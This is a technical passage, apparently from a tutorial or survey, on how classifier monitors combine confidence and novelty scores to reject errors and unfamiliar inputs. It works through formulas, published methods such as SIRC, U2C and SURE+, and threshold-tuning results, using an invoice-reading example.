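The monitor can lose money in three ways: by accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input, by rejecting a familiar input, and by accepting a novel one. Narasimhan and colleagues give each a weight and add them up:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(wrong and accepted) + c_in · P_in(rejected) + c_out · P_out(accepted)

P_in is a share of familiar inputs, and P_out is a share of novel ones. The weights sum to 1 because only their relative sizes matter. Since P_out is measured only over novel inputs, c_out must reflect both how often they occur and how much harm each one does. The formula penalizes accepting any novel input and never penalizes rejecting one, so it treats accepting a harmless novel input as a mistake.

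The decision on one input doesn't change the cost of any other, so the best rule simply takes the cheaper option for each input. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of an input x among familiar and novel inputs, which measure how common such inputs are in each group. Let p(y | x) be the true probability that a familiar input x belongs to class y. The best classifier answers with the most probable class, so its chance of error is 1 − max p(y | x). The two options then cost:

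- Reject: c_in · p_in(x)
- Accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − max p(y | x)) + c_out · p_out(x)

The monitor should reject when accepting costs more. Dividing both costs by p_in(x) gives the rule:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max p(y | x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The first term depends on the chance of error and the second on the density ratio, which measures how much more common the input is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. If p_in(x) is zero, the input never occurs among familiar inputs, so the monitor should always reject it.

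Two older rules are special cases. If accepting novel inputs costs nothing, c_out is 0 and the second term disappears:

1 − max p(y | x) > c_in/(1 − c_in)

This is Chow's rule of 1970. With c_in = 0.1, it rejects an input when the top probability is below 0.889. If errors on familiar inputs cost nothing instead, c_in and c_out sum to 1 and the first term disappears:

p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in/(1 − c_in)

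This is density-based rejection. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). The lemma implies that, among novelty detectors with the same false-alarm rate, one that thresholds the density ratio catches the largest share of novel inputs.

### Four documents

Suppose the wholesaler sets c_in to 0.1 and c_out to 0.3, which leaves a weight of 0.6 for accepted errors. Accepting an error on a familiar document then costs six times as much as sending a familiar document to the clerk. The rule gives these decisions for four documents:

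| Document | Top probability | Density ratio | Error term | Novelty term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible credit note | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.150 | 0.156 | Reject |
| Smudged invoice | 0.75 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | Reject |
| Clean invoice | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 | Accept |
| Invoice in an unusual layout | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.108 | Reject |

The monitor should reject the possible credit note even though such pages are only half as common among novel documents as among familiar ones. Chow's rule would accept it because its top probability is high, and density-based rejection would accept the smudged invoice.

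For the last document, neither term exceeds 0.1 but their sum does. Two separate alarms, each with a limit of 0.1, would therefore miss it. Lowering the limit for errors to 0.07 would catch it, but would also stop a document with an error term of 0.08 and a density ratio of 0, which the monitor should accept.

No threshold on either quantity alone gives all four decisions. A threshold on the top probability would have to reject the document with 0.99 and accept the one with 0.95. A threshold on the density ratio would have to reject 0, accept 0.1 and reject 0.12. The monitor can decide from the sum alone, but it needs both quantities to compute the sum, because rescaling one can't supply the information in the other.

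The same rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold that rises with the density ratio. With these costs, the monitor should reject a document when its top probability is below 0.833 + 0.5 × the density ratio. The threshold is 0.833 for a document that never occurs among novel ones. For the invoice in an unusual layout, it is 0.893, so the monitor should reject the invoice, whose top probability is 0.88. When the density ratio is above one third, the threshold exceeds 1, and the monitor should reject the document at any level of confidence.

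### When confidence fails at every threshold

Narasimhan and colleagues also show how badly MSP can perform when all novel inputs belong to one class that is missing from the training data. Suppose the classifier knows invoices, reminders and delivery notes, and the missing class is customs declarations. The table gives the true probabilities for four pages whose appearance doesn't settle what they are:

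| Page | Invoice | Reminder | Delivery note | Customs declaration | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.891 | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Even an ideally trained classifier spreads all its probability over the three classes it knows. It divides the true probability of each by their total, which is 0.9 for page A and 0.3 for page B, and gets one third for every class on both pages. These outputs don't show how likely the missing class is. A novelty detector meant to reject pages that are more likely than not to be declarations should accept A and reject B. But MSP is the same for both, so any threshold on it gets one of them wrong.

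Pages A and B follow the paper's example, in which the known classes are all equally likely. A monitor that also has to catch errors would reject both pages anyway, because the classifier can only guess among three classes. Pages C and D show that the problem also occurs without ties. If one page in ten is a declaration, the density ratios of C and D are 0.09 and 13.5. MSP is 0.90 for both, but with the costs used above, the monitor should accept C, which has a sum of 0.087, and reject D, which has a sum of 4.11.

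For any MSP threshold, Narasimhan and colleagues can construct a set of inputs on which nearly every decision is wrong. They again make the known classes equally likely for every input. If the threshold accepts these inputs, they suppose nearly all belong to the missing class. If it rejects them, they suppose nearly all belong to known classes. This is a worst case, and MSP may do much better on real data, as it did in Xia and Bouganis's tests on ImageNet-200. But the construction rules out any general guarantee for MSP. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that the maximum logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about the distribution of novel inputs.

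A high MSP can even be a sign of novelty. If the true probability of "invoice" is 0.3, MSP is 0.33 when the probability of a declaration is 0.1, but 0.75 when it is 0.6. In this setting, the best novelty rule can therefore be written as rejecting an input when its MSP is above a threshold, the opposite of normal practice. That threshold differs for each input and depends on true probabilities that the classifier doesn't have, so rejecting confident answers in general would be a mistake.

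### When one score is enough

A single quantity is enough if only one kind of failure matters, as in the two special cases. MSP is also enough if it equals the true top probability and the density ratio never falls as confidence falls, because both terms of the rule then rank inputs in the same order. The striped textures that ImageNet models labelled with high confidence violate this condition.

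*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives another condition by separating inputs the model answers correctly from those it answers incorrectly, whether they are familiar or novel. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is an input's density in the first group divided by its density in the second. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order is equally good. MSP does so if, for each input, it equals the probability that the answer is correct.

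This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average. Suppose the agent gives 100 documents a score of 0.8 and handles 80 of them correctly, so it is calibrated on them. If 50 are clean scans that it always gets right and 50 are smudged ones, of which it gets 30 right, a score that separated the two kinds would be more useful. Heng and Soh also prove that the gap between the two largest logits is an optimal score under the same condition, as long as the remaining classes have negligible probability.

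MSP can't meet the condition on inputs that certainly belong to an unknown class. Every answer on these inputs is wrong, so MSP would have to be 0, but the largest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. MSP can in principle meet the condition under changed conditions. Heng and Soh focus on that setting and argue that it is becoming more important because developers can adjust the label lists of newer models to suit the task. Their grouping also handles benign novelty correctly. For example, it places an invoice from a new supplier with the right answers if the agent reads it correctly.

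When the novel inputs do belong to unknown classes, the chance of a right answer is a product:

P(familiar | x) · max p(y | x)

A score that estimates this chance combines both kinds of information in a single number. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that a network can learn the product as one output. Developers train it with an extra class for outside examples and use the highest probability among the known classes as the score. Suppose a page has a 0.5 probability of being familiar, and the top class would have a probability of 0.9 if it were. The ideal network's score is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

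Outlier exposure leads to a slightly different ideal score:

P(familiar | x) · (max p(y | x) − 1/K) + 1/K

With three classes, the same page scores 0.62. A second page, with a 90 percent chance of being familiar and a top probability of 0.5, has the same product, 0.45, but an outlier-exposure score of only 0.48. Outlier exposure therefore gives more weight to the classifier's confidence than the product does.

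### Other ways to set the trade-off

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, define the best monitor in three ways. The first sets a cost for each outcome. If accepting an error on a familiar input costs 1, the monitor should reject when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁

Here r(x) is the chance of error, g(x) is the density ratio, and π is the share of all inputs that are novel. The loss is ε₁ for rejecting a familiar input, ε₂ for accepting a novel one, and ε₃ for rejecting a novel one.

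This is the earlier rule with the share of novel inputs written out. The weights in the four-document example could come from a company where one document in ten is novel, an accepted misreading costs 60 euros, rejecting a familiar document costs 10, accepting a novel one costs 270, and rejecting a novel one costs nothing. On the new formula's scale, the invoice in an unusual layout scores 0.18, just above the limit of 0.167, so the monitor should reject it. If only one document in twenty were novel, the invoice would score 0.15 and the monitor should accept it, even though its chance of error and density ratio would be the same.

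Under this formula, a single estimate of the chance that an answer is right is enough if every answer on a novel input is wrong, accepting one costs the same as accepting any other error, and every rejection costs the same. The rule then rejects an input when that chance, the product P(familiar | x) · max p(y | x), falls below 1 − ε₁. A company that loses 270 euros from one kind of error and 60 from the other needs to know the two factors separately.

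Costs can be hard to state in the same units, so the other two models use limits instead. The second requires the monitor to accept at least a certain share of familiar inputs and at most a certain share of novel ones. Among the monitors that meet both limits, the best has the lowest error rate on accepted familiar inputs. The third replaces the limit on novel inputs with a minimum on precision, which here means the share of accepted inputs that are familiar.

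Precision depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a monitor accepts 70 percent of familiar documents and 20 percent of novel ones. If it sees 900 familiar and 100 novel documents, it accepts 630 and 20, so its precision is 97 percent. If it sees 500 of each, it accepts 350 and 100, and its precision falls to 78 percent. A developer therefore has to estimate the share of novel inputs when using the third model, but not when using the second.

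All three models lead to a rule of the same form, which rejects an input when r(x) + μ · g(x) exceeds a limit λ. Only the values of μ and λ differ. If many inputs fall exactly on the limit, the best monitor may have to accept some of them at random.

Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data whose true distributions they know. Each input is a single number. The three known classes follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and novel inputs follow a narrower curve centred on 3. Novel inputs are therefore most common in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's top probability is about 0.91. The monitor must accept at least 70 percent of familiar inputs and at most 20 percent of novel ones.

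| Score | AUROC for novelty | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio alone | 88% | 15.7% |
| Chance of error alone | 76% | Cannot meet both limits |
| Both, with μ fixed at 0.2 | 86% | 14.3% |
| Both, with μ chosen to suit the limits | 88% | 13.3% |

The density ratio is the best possible novelty detector, but it leaves more errors among the accepted inputs than either combination. The chance of error is the best possible error detector, but it accepts too many novel inputs. Every score uses the true distributions, so better estimates could not remove these weaknesses.

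Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give an explicit formula for μ in a related model. The monitor must accept at least a share t of familiar inputs. Subject to that, it minimises (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted familiar inputs plus α times the share of novel inputs it accepts. The best weight is

μ = α · t/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, μ is 0.9. If the developer cares less about novel inputs and sets α to 0.2, μ falls to 0.225. The formula doesn't require the share of novel inputs in use, which helps because developers rarely know that share and it can change over time.

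### Estimating the two quantities

The rule in *SCOD* works for any classifier, however poor, provided that r(x) is the true chance that that classifier is wrong on the input. A monitor has only an estimate of this chance. For the misread invoice, the true chance of error was close to 1, but a monitor that relied on the agent's score of 0.98 would estimate it at 0.02 and accept the payment.

Developers can check estimates of r(x) on labelled familiar documents. The density ratio is harder to estimate because it also requires the density of novel inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that developers can hardly expect to have a sample of these inputs, since novelty detection assumes they are unlike the classifier's training data.

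Density models avoid this difficulty by scoring an input only on its density under the distribution of familiar inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that this score ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier that separates familiar inputs from uniform noise, which for images means random pixels. There is little reason to expect that a monitor that has learned to tell invoices from random pixels can also tell them from credit notes.

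Collecting more familiar data does not solve the problem either. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm that sees only familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal monitor for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions. The only exception is the trivial case where the algorithm has just one monitor to choose from.

For example, suppose two companies receive the same kinds of invoice, so their training data look the same. At the first, most novel documents are credit notes, so an invoice with a minus sign beside one of its amounts has a high density ratio. At the second, most are customs declarations, so an invoice that lists the weight and origin of the goods has a high density ratio. An algorithm that is given only the invoices can't distinguish the two companies, so it can't choose the right monitor for each.

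The theorem does not rule out success with particular kinds of novelty. For example, a developer can assume that novel inputs lie far from the training data, and the monitor may work well if that is true. Unlabelled documents that the agent receives in use can also help. If pages with minus signs are much more common in these documents than in the training data, some of the documents may well be credit notes.

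## Building one alarm from two scores

Developers can't apply the optimal rule directly because they don't know the true chance of error or the density ratio. They usually have MSP and a novelty score that isn't on a probability scale. Several formulas combine two such scores into one decision. Let S₁ be the confidence score and S₂ the novelty score, with higher values of both meaning safer inputs. If the novelty score is a distance, S₂ is the negative of that distance.

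### Sums and products

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

S₁ + c · S₂

ViM ranks inputs by a sum of this kind, with energy as S₁ and the residual as S₂. A sum gives a change in the novelty score the same weight everywhere, even when the input is well within the normal range. Suppose the residual of the wholesaler's routine invoices averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The monitor uses MSP as S₁, sets c to 0.1 and accepts a page when the sum is at least 0.70. A page with an average residual then needs an MSP of at least 0.90.

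The agent reads one invoice correctly with an MSP of 0.93 and a residual of 2.4, but the monitor rejects it because the sum is 0.69. The agent misreads another with an MSP of 0.85 and a residual of 1.4, and the monitor accepts it because the sum is 0.71. Both residuals are ordinary for invoices, but the small difference between them outweighs a large difference in confidence. A smaller c would reduce this problem but weaken novelty detection. Xia and Bouganis found the same trade-off in their ImageNet-200 data, where a sum could improve novelty detection only by giving up much of its error detection.

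GradNorm, another novelty detector, in effect multiplies two scores:

S₁ · S₂

Multiplying the two scores makes sense only if the novelty scale has a meaningful zero, and often it doesn't. Suppose page A has a novelty score of 10 and page B has 8, while the other score is 0.90 for A and 0.99 for B. A ranks higher, with a product of 9.0 against 7.9. Adding 100 to every novelty score doesn't change which page is more novel, but B now ranks higher, with 106.9 against 99. Xia and Bouganis also found that the product separated errors from correct answers poorly at high confidence.

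### SIRC

Their own method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), uses the novelty score only when it is unusually low:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a]))

S₁max is the highest possible confidence, which is 1 for MSP. The developer sets a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. For a typical familiar input, the second factor is close to 1, so C depends almost entirely on confidence. As S₂ falls below a, the factor grows exponentially.

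Take a customs declaration with an MSP of 0.946 and a residual of 5. S₂ is −5, a is −2 − 3 × 0.5 = −3.5, and b is 1/0.5 = 2. The exponent is −2 × (−5 + 3.5) = 3, so the second factor is 1 + 20.1 = 21.1. The declaration is 0.054 short of full confidence, which gives C = −0.054 × 21.1 = −1.14. With a threshold of −0.105, which again corresponds to an MSP of 0.90 for an average page, the monitor makes these decisions:

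| Page | MSP | Residual | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 0.946 | 2 | −0.057 | Accept |
| Invoice read correctly | 0.93 | 2.4 | −0.078 | Accept |
| Invoice misread | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.152 | Reject |
| Customs declaration | 0.946 | 5 | −1.14 | Reject |
| Customs declaration, higher confidence | 0.998 | 5 | −0.042 | Accept |

SIRC corrects both mistakes that the sum made, but it accepts the last page. In effect, it applies a confidence threshold that rises from 0.90 at a residual of 2 to 0.995 at a residual of 5. Unlike the optimal rule's threshold, this one never goes above 1, so a page with an MSP of exactly 1 passes however strange it is. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule doesn't have SIRC's multiplicative form, so SIRC can fall short of the optimum.

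SIRC also assumes that S₂ carries no information about errors on familiar inputs but does add information about novelty. A developer can check the first part on labelled familiar data, though not the second. Xia and Bouganis tested the method on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better), with right answers as the good cases:

| Cases to reject | MSP | SIRC with MSP and residual |
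|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Near unknown classes | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Plants and animals | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 19.8% |
| Random noise | 56.8% | 11.0% |
| Average of nine novel sets | 43.3% | 35.0% |

SIRC preserved MSP's error detection and improved novelty detection on average, but the residual did not help detect unknown classes similar to the known ones. A poor second score also did little harm to SIRC. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38 percent, well below chance, but SIRC's FPR95 was 27.3 percent, close to MSP's 26.5. ViM, which adds the same residual to energy, had an FPR95 of 44.6 percent on those frames, compared with 14.2 for energy alone.

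### Combining percentiles

In October 2026, Shin and Kim published a combination that puts both scores on the same scale first. Their detector, CANARY, replaces each score with its percentile among validation inputs that the model classified correctly. If a page's MSP is higher than that of only 20 percent of those inputs, its confidence percentile s_m is 0.20. If its features are farther from the training examples than those of 99 percent of the inputs, its typicality s_r is 0.01. The combined score is

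w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

With w = 0.8, this page scores −2.2, compared with −0.7 for a page at the middle of both scales. The formula is a weighted product of the percentiles, but changing the zero point or units of the original scores no longer affects the result.

The two scores may also largely repeat each other, which percentiles don't fix. Shin and Kim compared distances to all training examples with distances to examples of the predicted class. On a vision transformer, the class-specific distance used alone had an AUROC about 5.6 points higher for detecting errors. When each distance was combined with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because MSP already contained most of the information about how well the classes separate. A developer should therefore judge a second score by how much adding it to MSP improves detection.

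CANARY ignores the 512 feature directions in which training examples vary most and measures distance in the rest. It compares an input only with examples of the predicted class, so a page classified as an invoice is scored by how unusual it is for an invoice. Measured by excess AURC, it matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 tests on five networks. The gains were larger where MSP was weaker. On two versions of one transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 points where MSP worked less well and by 0.08 where it worked better. These tests used known classes under changed conditions, so they provide little evidence about new types of document, such as customs declarations.

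### The plug-in estimator

Narasimhan and colleagues substitute available scores directly into the optimal rule. Their black-box version rejects an input when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · S₁ − c_out/S₂ < 1 − 2c_in − c_out

This rule is optimal if S₁ is the true top probability and S₂ is the true density of familiar inputs divided by that of novel ones. With the earlier costs of 0.1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.5. The possible credit note had a top probability of 0.99 and was half as common among novel documents as among familiar ones, so S₂ is 2. The left side is 0.594 − 0.15 = 0.444, which is below the limit, so the monitor rejects the page.

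Real novelty scores are not density ratios. Multiplying S₂ by ten would give the credit note a score of 20 and make the left side 0.579, so the page would pass. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using estimates is at most a fixed multiple of their average errors. The rule is therefore nearly optimal when both estimates are good, but the bound guarantees little for a score that only ranks novelty well.

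Their experiments in 2023 confirmed how much depends on the second score. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, tested it on equal numbers of familiar and novel images, and measured the area under a risk curve in which accepting a novel image cost three times as much as accepting an error. Lower figures are better:

| Rule | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.270 | 0.355 |
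| Plug-in with residual | 0.204 | 0.461 |
| Plug-in with feature size | 0.223 | 0.241 |

The plug-in rule with the residual was the best of the four on house numbers and the worst on textures. On ImageNet, it beat MSP on five of eight novel sets and lost on the other three. With feature size as the second score, it lost to MSP on all eight. SIRC gained less than the plug-in rule on CIFAR-100, but it lost much less when the residual was misleading.

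Another version estimates the density ratio from unlabelled inputs that the model receives in use. It trains a classifier to tell these inputs from familiar training data, which gives an estimate of how much more common each input is in use than in the training data. It then corrects this estimate for the familiar inputs that the model also receives in use. If 90 percent of the wholesaler's incoming documents are familiar and a certain kind of page is 1.2 times as common among all incoming documents as in the training data, its density ratio is (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3. The 90 percent share can be estimated from pages that certainly aren't novel, because they should be 0.9 times as common among incoming documents as in the training data.

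This version had the lowest risk on five of seven sets when the stream contained the same kind of novelty as the test. When the kinds differed, the black-box rules often did better. For example, on house numbers, the version trained on a stream with other novel images had a risk of 0.289, against 0.204 for the black-box rule with the residual. The wholesaler could use this version to learn about credit notes that already arrive regularly, but it would help less with a document type that first appears next year.

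### Unified uncertainty calibration

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, start from a common practice that they call reject-or-classify. The monitor rejects every input whose novelty score u exceeds a threshold and lets the model classify the rest, without considering the two kinds of uncertainty together. Their alternative, U2C, turns novelty into one more class:

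1. It finds the 5 percent of familiar validation inputs with the highest novelty scores and relabels them as "reject".
2. It learns a function τ that converts the novelty score into a logit, by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled data.
3. It applies softmax to the original logits together with τ(u).

The routine invoice, with logits of 6, 3 and 1, had the same MSP as the customs declaration, with logits of 3, 0 and −2. The extra class separates the two pages if the reject logit is 2 for the invoice and 4 for the declaration, because their probabilities of rejection are then 0.02 and 0.72.

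The method depends on the most unusual familiar inputs resembling the novel ones that arrive later. It also accepts any input whose largest ordinary logit exceeds the reject logit. With a reject logit of 4, a customs declaration with logits of 6, 3 and 1 would pass, although reject-or-classify might have stopped it. Such a declaration falls in what Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call the "Dunning-Kruger" region, where training data is scarce but the network is very confident. An ambiguous invoice with logits of 6, 5.5 and 1 would pass too. To catch likely errors, the monitor also needs a threshold on the highest probability among the known classes.

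On ImageNet, with a nearest-neighbour novelty score, reject-or-classify accepted 58.5 percent of photographs of unknown plants and animals, while U2C accepted 51.1 percent. On NINCO, a set of unknown classes that resemble the known ones, reject-or-classify accepted 73.3 percent and U2C accepted 68.2 percent. However, U2C had a slightly higher error rate on known classes under changed conditions, where a rejection counts as an error. Its error rate was 73.7 percent on corrupted images, compared with 72.7 percent for reject-or-classify, and 82.1 percent on artistic renderings, compared with 81.4 percent.

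### Two separate thresholds

A monitor can also leave the scores separate and accept an input only if both pass:

S₁ ≥ t₁ and S₂ ≥ t₂

If each score has its own threshold and crossing either one raises the alarm, the scores don't need common units, and the clerk can see which one stopped a document. But two thresholds can raise more false alarms than one. If each rejects 5 percent of right answers, together they reject between 5 and 10 percent, depending on how often they reject the same ones. They also miss an input that is slightly doubtful on both scores but crosses neither threshold, such as the earlier invoice in an unusual layout.

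In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate monitors in this form, and they propose two measures for it. DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds can reach on the test data. F1 is 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall). Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the number of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, divided by the total number of familiar inputs.

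In the ten-document example, the best threshold on confidence alone is 0.66. It accepts nine documents, six of which are familiar and read correctly. Precision is 6/9, recall is 6/8, and F1 is 0.71. Suppose a novelty score separates the new supplier's invoice and the customs declaration from the other documents. Used alone, it gives an F1 of 0.75. The two thresholds together reject those two documents and the invoice with the wrong supplier, which raises F1 to 0.80. Part of the gain comes from rejecting the new supplier's invoice, which the agent had read correctly.

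DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage of familiar inputs, so each point on the curve uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at that coverage level. DS-AURC is the area under this curve.

### How much a second score adds

Li and colleagues tested a range of novelty scores as partners for MSP on OpenOOD, a standard collection of novelty tests. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs. Lower figures are better:

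| Model and familiar data | Novel images | MSP alone | Best single score | MSP with best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 203 | 198 (SIRC) | 196 (SIRC) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 368 | 336 (ReAct) | 313 (GRAM) |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 241 | 241 (MSP) | 226 (Mahalanobis) |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 98 | 93 (KL matching) | 77 (Mahalanobis) |

KL matching compares the model's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. On CIFAR-100, pairing MSP with GRAM lowered the figure for far novelty by 15 percent, while the best pairing for near novelty lowered it by only 3 percent. GRAM alone had the worst far-novelty result of any score, 549. It is poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but that matters less when MSP is used for that purpose.

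The comparison favours pairs in several ways. A pair can always match either of its scores alone, because a low enough threshold on the other score accepts everything. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee that double scoring never makes evaluation results worse. The guarantee holds only because the measures use thresholds chosen with the test labels, which a working monitor doesn't have. Even a second score made of random numbers would tend to lower DS-AURC slightly, since some of its thresholds would remove a few extra errors by chance. When Li and colleagues used MSP in both roles, the far figure on CIFAR-100 fell by 0.5, even though the second score added no information.

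The choice of baseline matters more. When the baseline is the best single score instead of MSP, the gain shrinks from 55 to 23 points on far novelty and from 6 to 2 on near novelty. The table also shows the best of many partner scores, again chosen on the test data. Energy, a more ordinary partner score, lowered the far-novelty figure only to 342.

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt the calculations. Li and colleagues define the monitor as accepting an input only if both scores pass, so swapping the scores' roles should change nothing. Yet for near novelty they report a DS-AURC of 198 with MSP as the confidence score and ViM as the novelty score, and 673 with the roles reversed. The second result also breaks the guarantee, because MSP alone scores 203. They conclude that ViM is a poor confidence score, but the 673 probably comes from a calculation error. The main comparison always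 used MSP as the confidence score and shows no such contradiction.

A second score hardly helps with near novelty on smaller models, but it can help more on larger ones. On DINOv3, adding ReAct to MSP lowered DS-AURC from 168 to 146 for near novelty and from 48 to 39 for far novelty. The improvement for near novelty is 13 percent, more than four times the percentage improvement on CIFAR-100. This fits the finding that novelty detection improves as pretrained features get better.

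### SURE+

Li and colleagues also developed SURE+, a training recipe intended to make both scores more useful. Unlike OpenMix, it uses no photographs of outside objects as examples of novelty. It has four main parts:

- RegMixup trains on blends of two familiar images, with labels blended in the same proportions.
- RegPixMix mixes training images with textures but keeps their original labels.
- An optimiser called F-SAM looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.
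- The final network uses a running average of the weights from training, with its normalisation statistics recalculated afterwards.

On CIFAR-100, SURE+ lowered the DS-AURC of MSP from 202 to 173 for near novelty and from 368 to 314 for far novelty. For near novelty, retraining the model with SURE+ helped about five times as much as adding the best second score to the original model. Adding a nearest-neighbour score to the retrained model lowered the far-novelty figure further, to 253. Some of the improvement came from better classification, since accuracy rose from 77.3 to 81.7 percent.

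Switching to F-SAM worsened the far figure for MSP from 356 to 368, although Li and colleagues say that every part of the recipe contributes. Adding RegPixMix then cut the figure to 314. On DINOv3, ordinary training with ReAct added (146) did better on near novelty than SURE+ with MSP alone (156), so a developer with a strong pretrained model may gain more from a second score than from retraining.

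### Setting thresholds before the novelty is known

A more realistic test fixes the thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues chose them on a validation set of CIFAR-100 images, with CIFAR-10 images as the novel ones. They then tested the monitor on other CIFAR-100 images and on handwritten digits, using MSP and ReAct as the scores. The table gives F1, for which higher is better:

| Scores used | Validation | Test, thresholds from validation | Test, thresholds tuned on the test |
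|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still did slightly better than ReAct, by 1.1 points, on a kind of novelty not used in tuning. But the wrong thresholds lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points, and ReAct alone with the right threshold would have beaten it easily. The best MSP threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation set but only 0.371 on the test set, where the pair worked better when most rejections were based on the ReAct score. These results come from one pair of scores and one new kind of novelty, so the exact numbers may not hold for other monitors.

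Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose the threshold on a larger scale, for monitors with a single score. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including unknown classes, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. Each monitor had to reject the classifier's wrong outputs, whatever their cause. For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of labelled data: familiar images alone, familiar images with that threat, familiar images with the eight other threats, and all of these together.

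They first chose the threshold with the best F1, this time treating wrong outputs as the cases to find. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every output. If a tuning set has 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, rejecting all 100 gives an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that rejects 64 of the wrong outputs and only 4 of the right ones is far more useful, but its F1 is lower, at 0.86.

The geometric mean, or g-mean, avoids this:

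g-mean = √(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of right outputs accepted)

It is zero for the monitor that rejects everything and 0.80 for the other. Dang and colleagues also tried balancing the tuning set by repeating examples from the smaller group before computing F1. The resulting monitors were more cautious and missed fewer errors, but they rejected more correct answers.

Results were best when the developer knew the threat. When the developer didn't, tuning on familiar data alone with the g-mean was the best choice overall. Adding a broad collection of other threats to the tuning data did not help, and once they were added, including the real threat made no detectable difference. Dang and colleagues explain that a varied collection spreads out the scores of both right and wrong outputs, so the best threshold for the whole collection doesn't suit any particular threat.

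A developer who tunes only on familiar data can choose a worse threshold, as the ten documents show. Among the eight familiar documents, a confidence threshold of 0.66 gives the highest g-mean, 0.71. It accepts all six right answers and rejects one of the two errors, but it lets through the customs declaration, which scored 0.74. If the wholesaler had known about both novel documents, the best threshold would have been 0.81, which stops the declaration and still accepts the new supplier's invoice.

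The usual rule of accepting 95 percent of right answers did worse than tuning for the g-mean on both balanced measures, F1 and the g-mean itself, with all four kinds of tuning set. It accepted more right answers but missed more wrong ones. The rule would therefore be too lenient for a wholesaler that can send more than one correct document in twenty to the clerk.

Even that rate may not hold on new data. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set their thresholds on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested them on the other half. With Mahalanobis distance, the error rate, which counts rejections as errors, was 24.9 percent on the first half and 34.1 percent on the second. With their other three novelty scores, the two halves differed by less than 1 percentage point, so the extra errors must have come mostly from needless rejections. A developer should check the false-alarm rate on familiar data that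 wasn't used to build the monitor.

Familiar data can't show how much weight to give the novelty score. If the score doesn't help predict errors on familiar inputs, tuning on those errors will push its weight towards zero, however useful it would be for detecting customs declarations. SIRC avoids this by setting its constants from the spread of the novelty score instead of from performance. With separate thresholds, the wholesaler could tune the confidence threshold on past misreadings and set the novelty threshold by how many routine invoices the clerk has time to check. If the wholesaler expects credit notes in particular, the results of Dang and colleagues suggest adding real credit notes to the tuning data and leaving out sheet music.

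## Robots and other agents that act step by step

A robot's mistakes carry over to later steps because each action changes what it sees next. An invoice agent doesn't have this problem, since misreading one page doesn't change the next. If a robot arm grips a block slightly off centre, the block hangs at an angle. The robot may never have seen a tilted block in training, so its next movement is less reliable and it may drop the block. Even without this effect, the chance of an error would grow with the number of steps. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 60 percent of the time.

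The off-centre grip is an error in a familiar situation, and the tilted block is a novel situation that the error created. A novelty detector would miss the bad grip but might catch the tilted block a moment later. The late alarm only helps if there is still time to stop the robot, so researchers measure how early an alarm comes as well as whether it is right.

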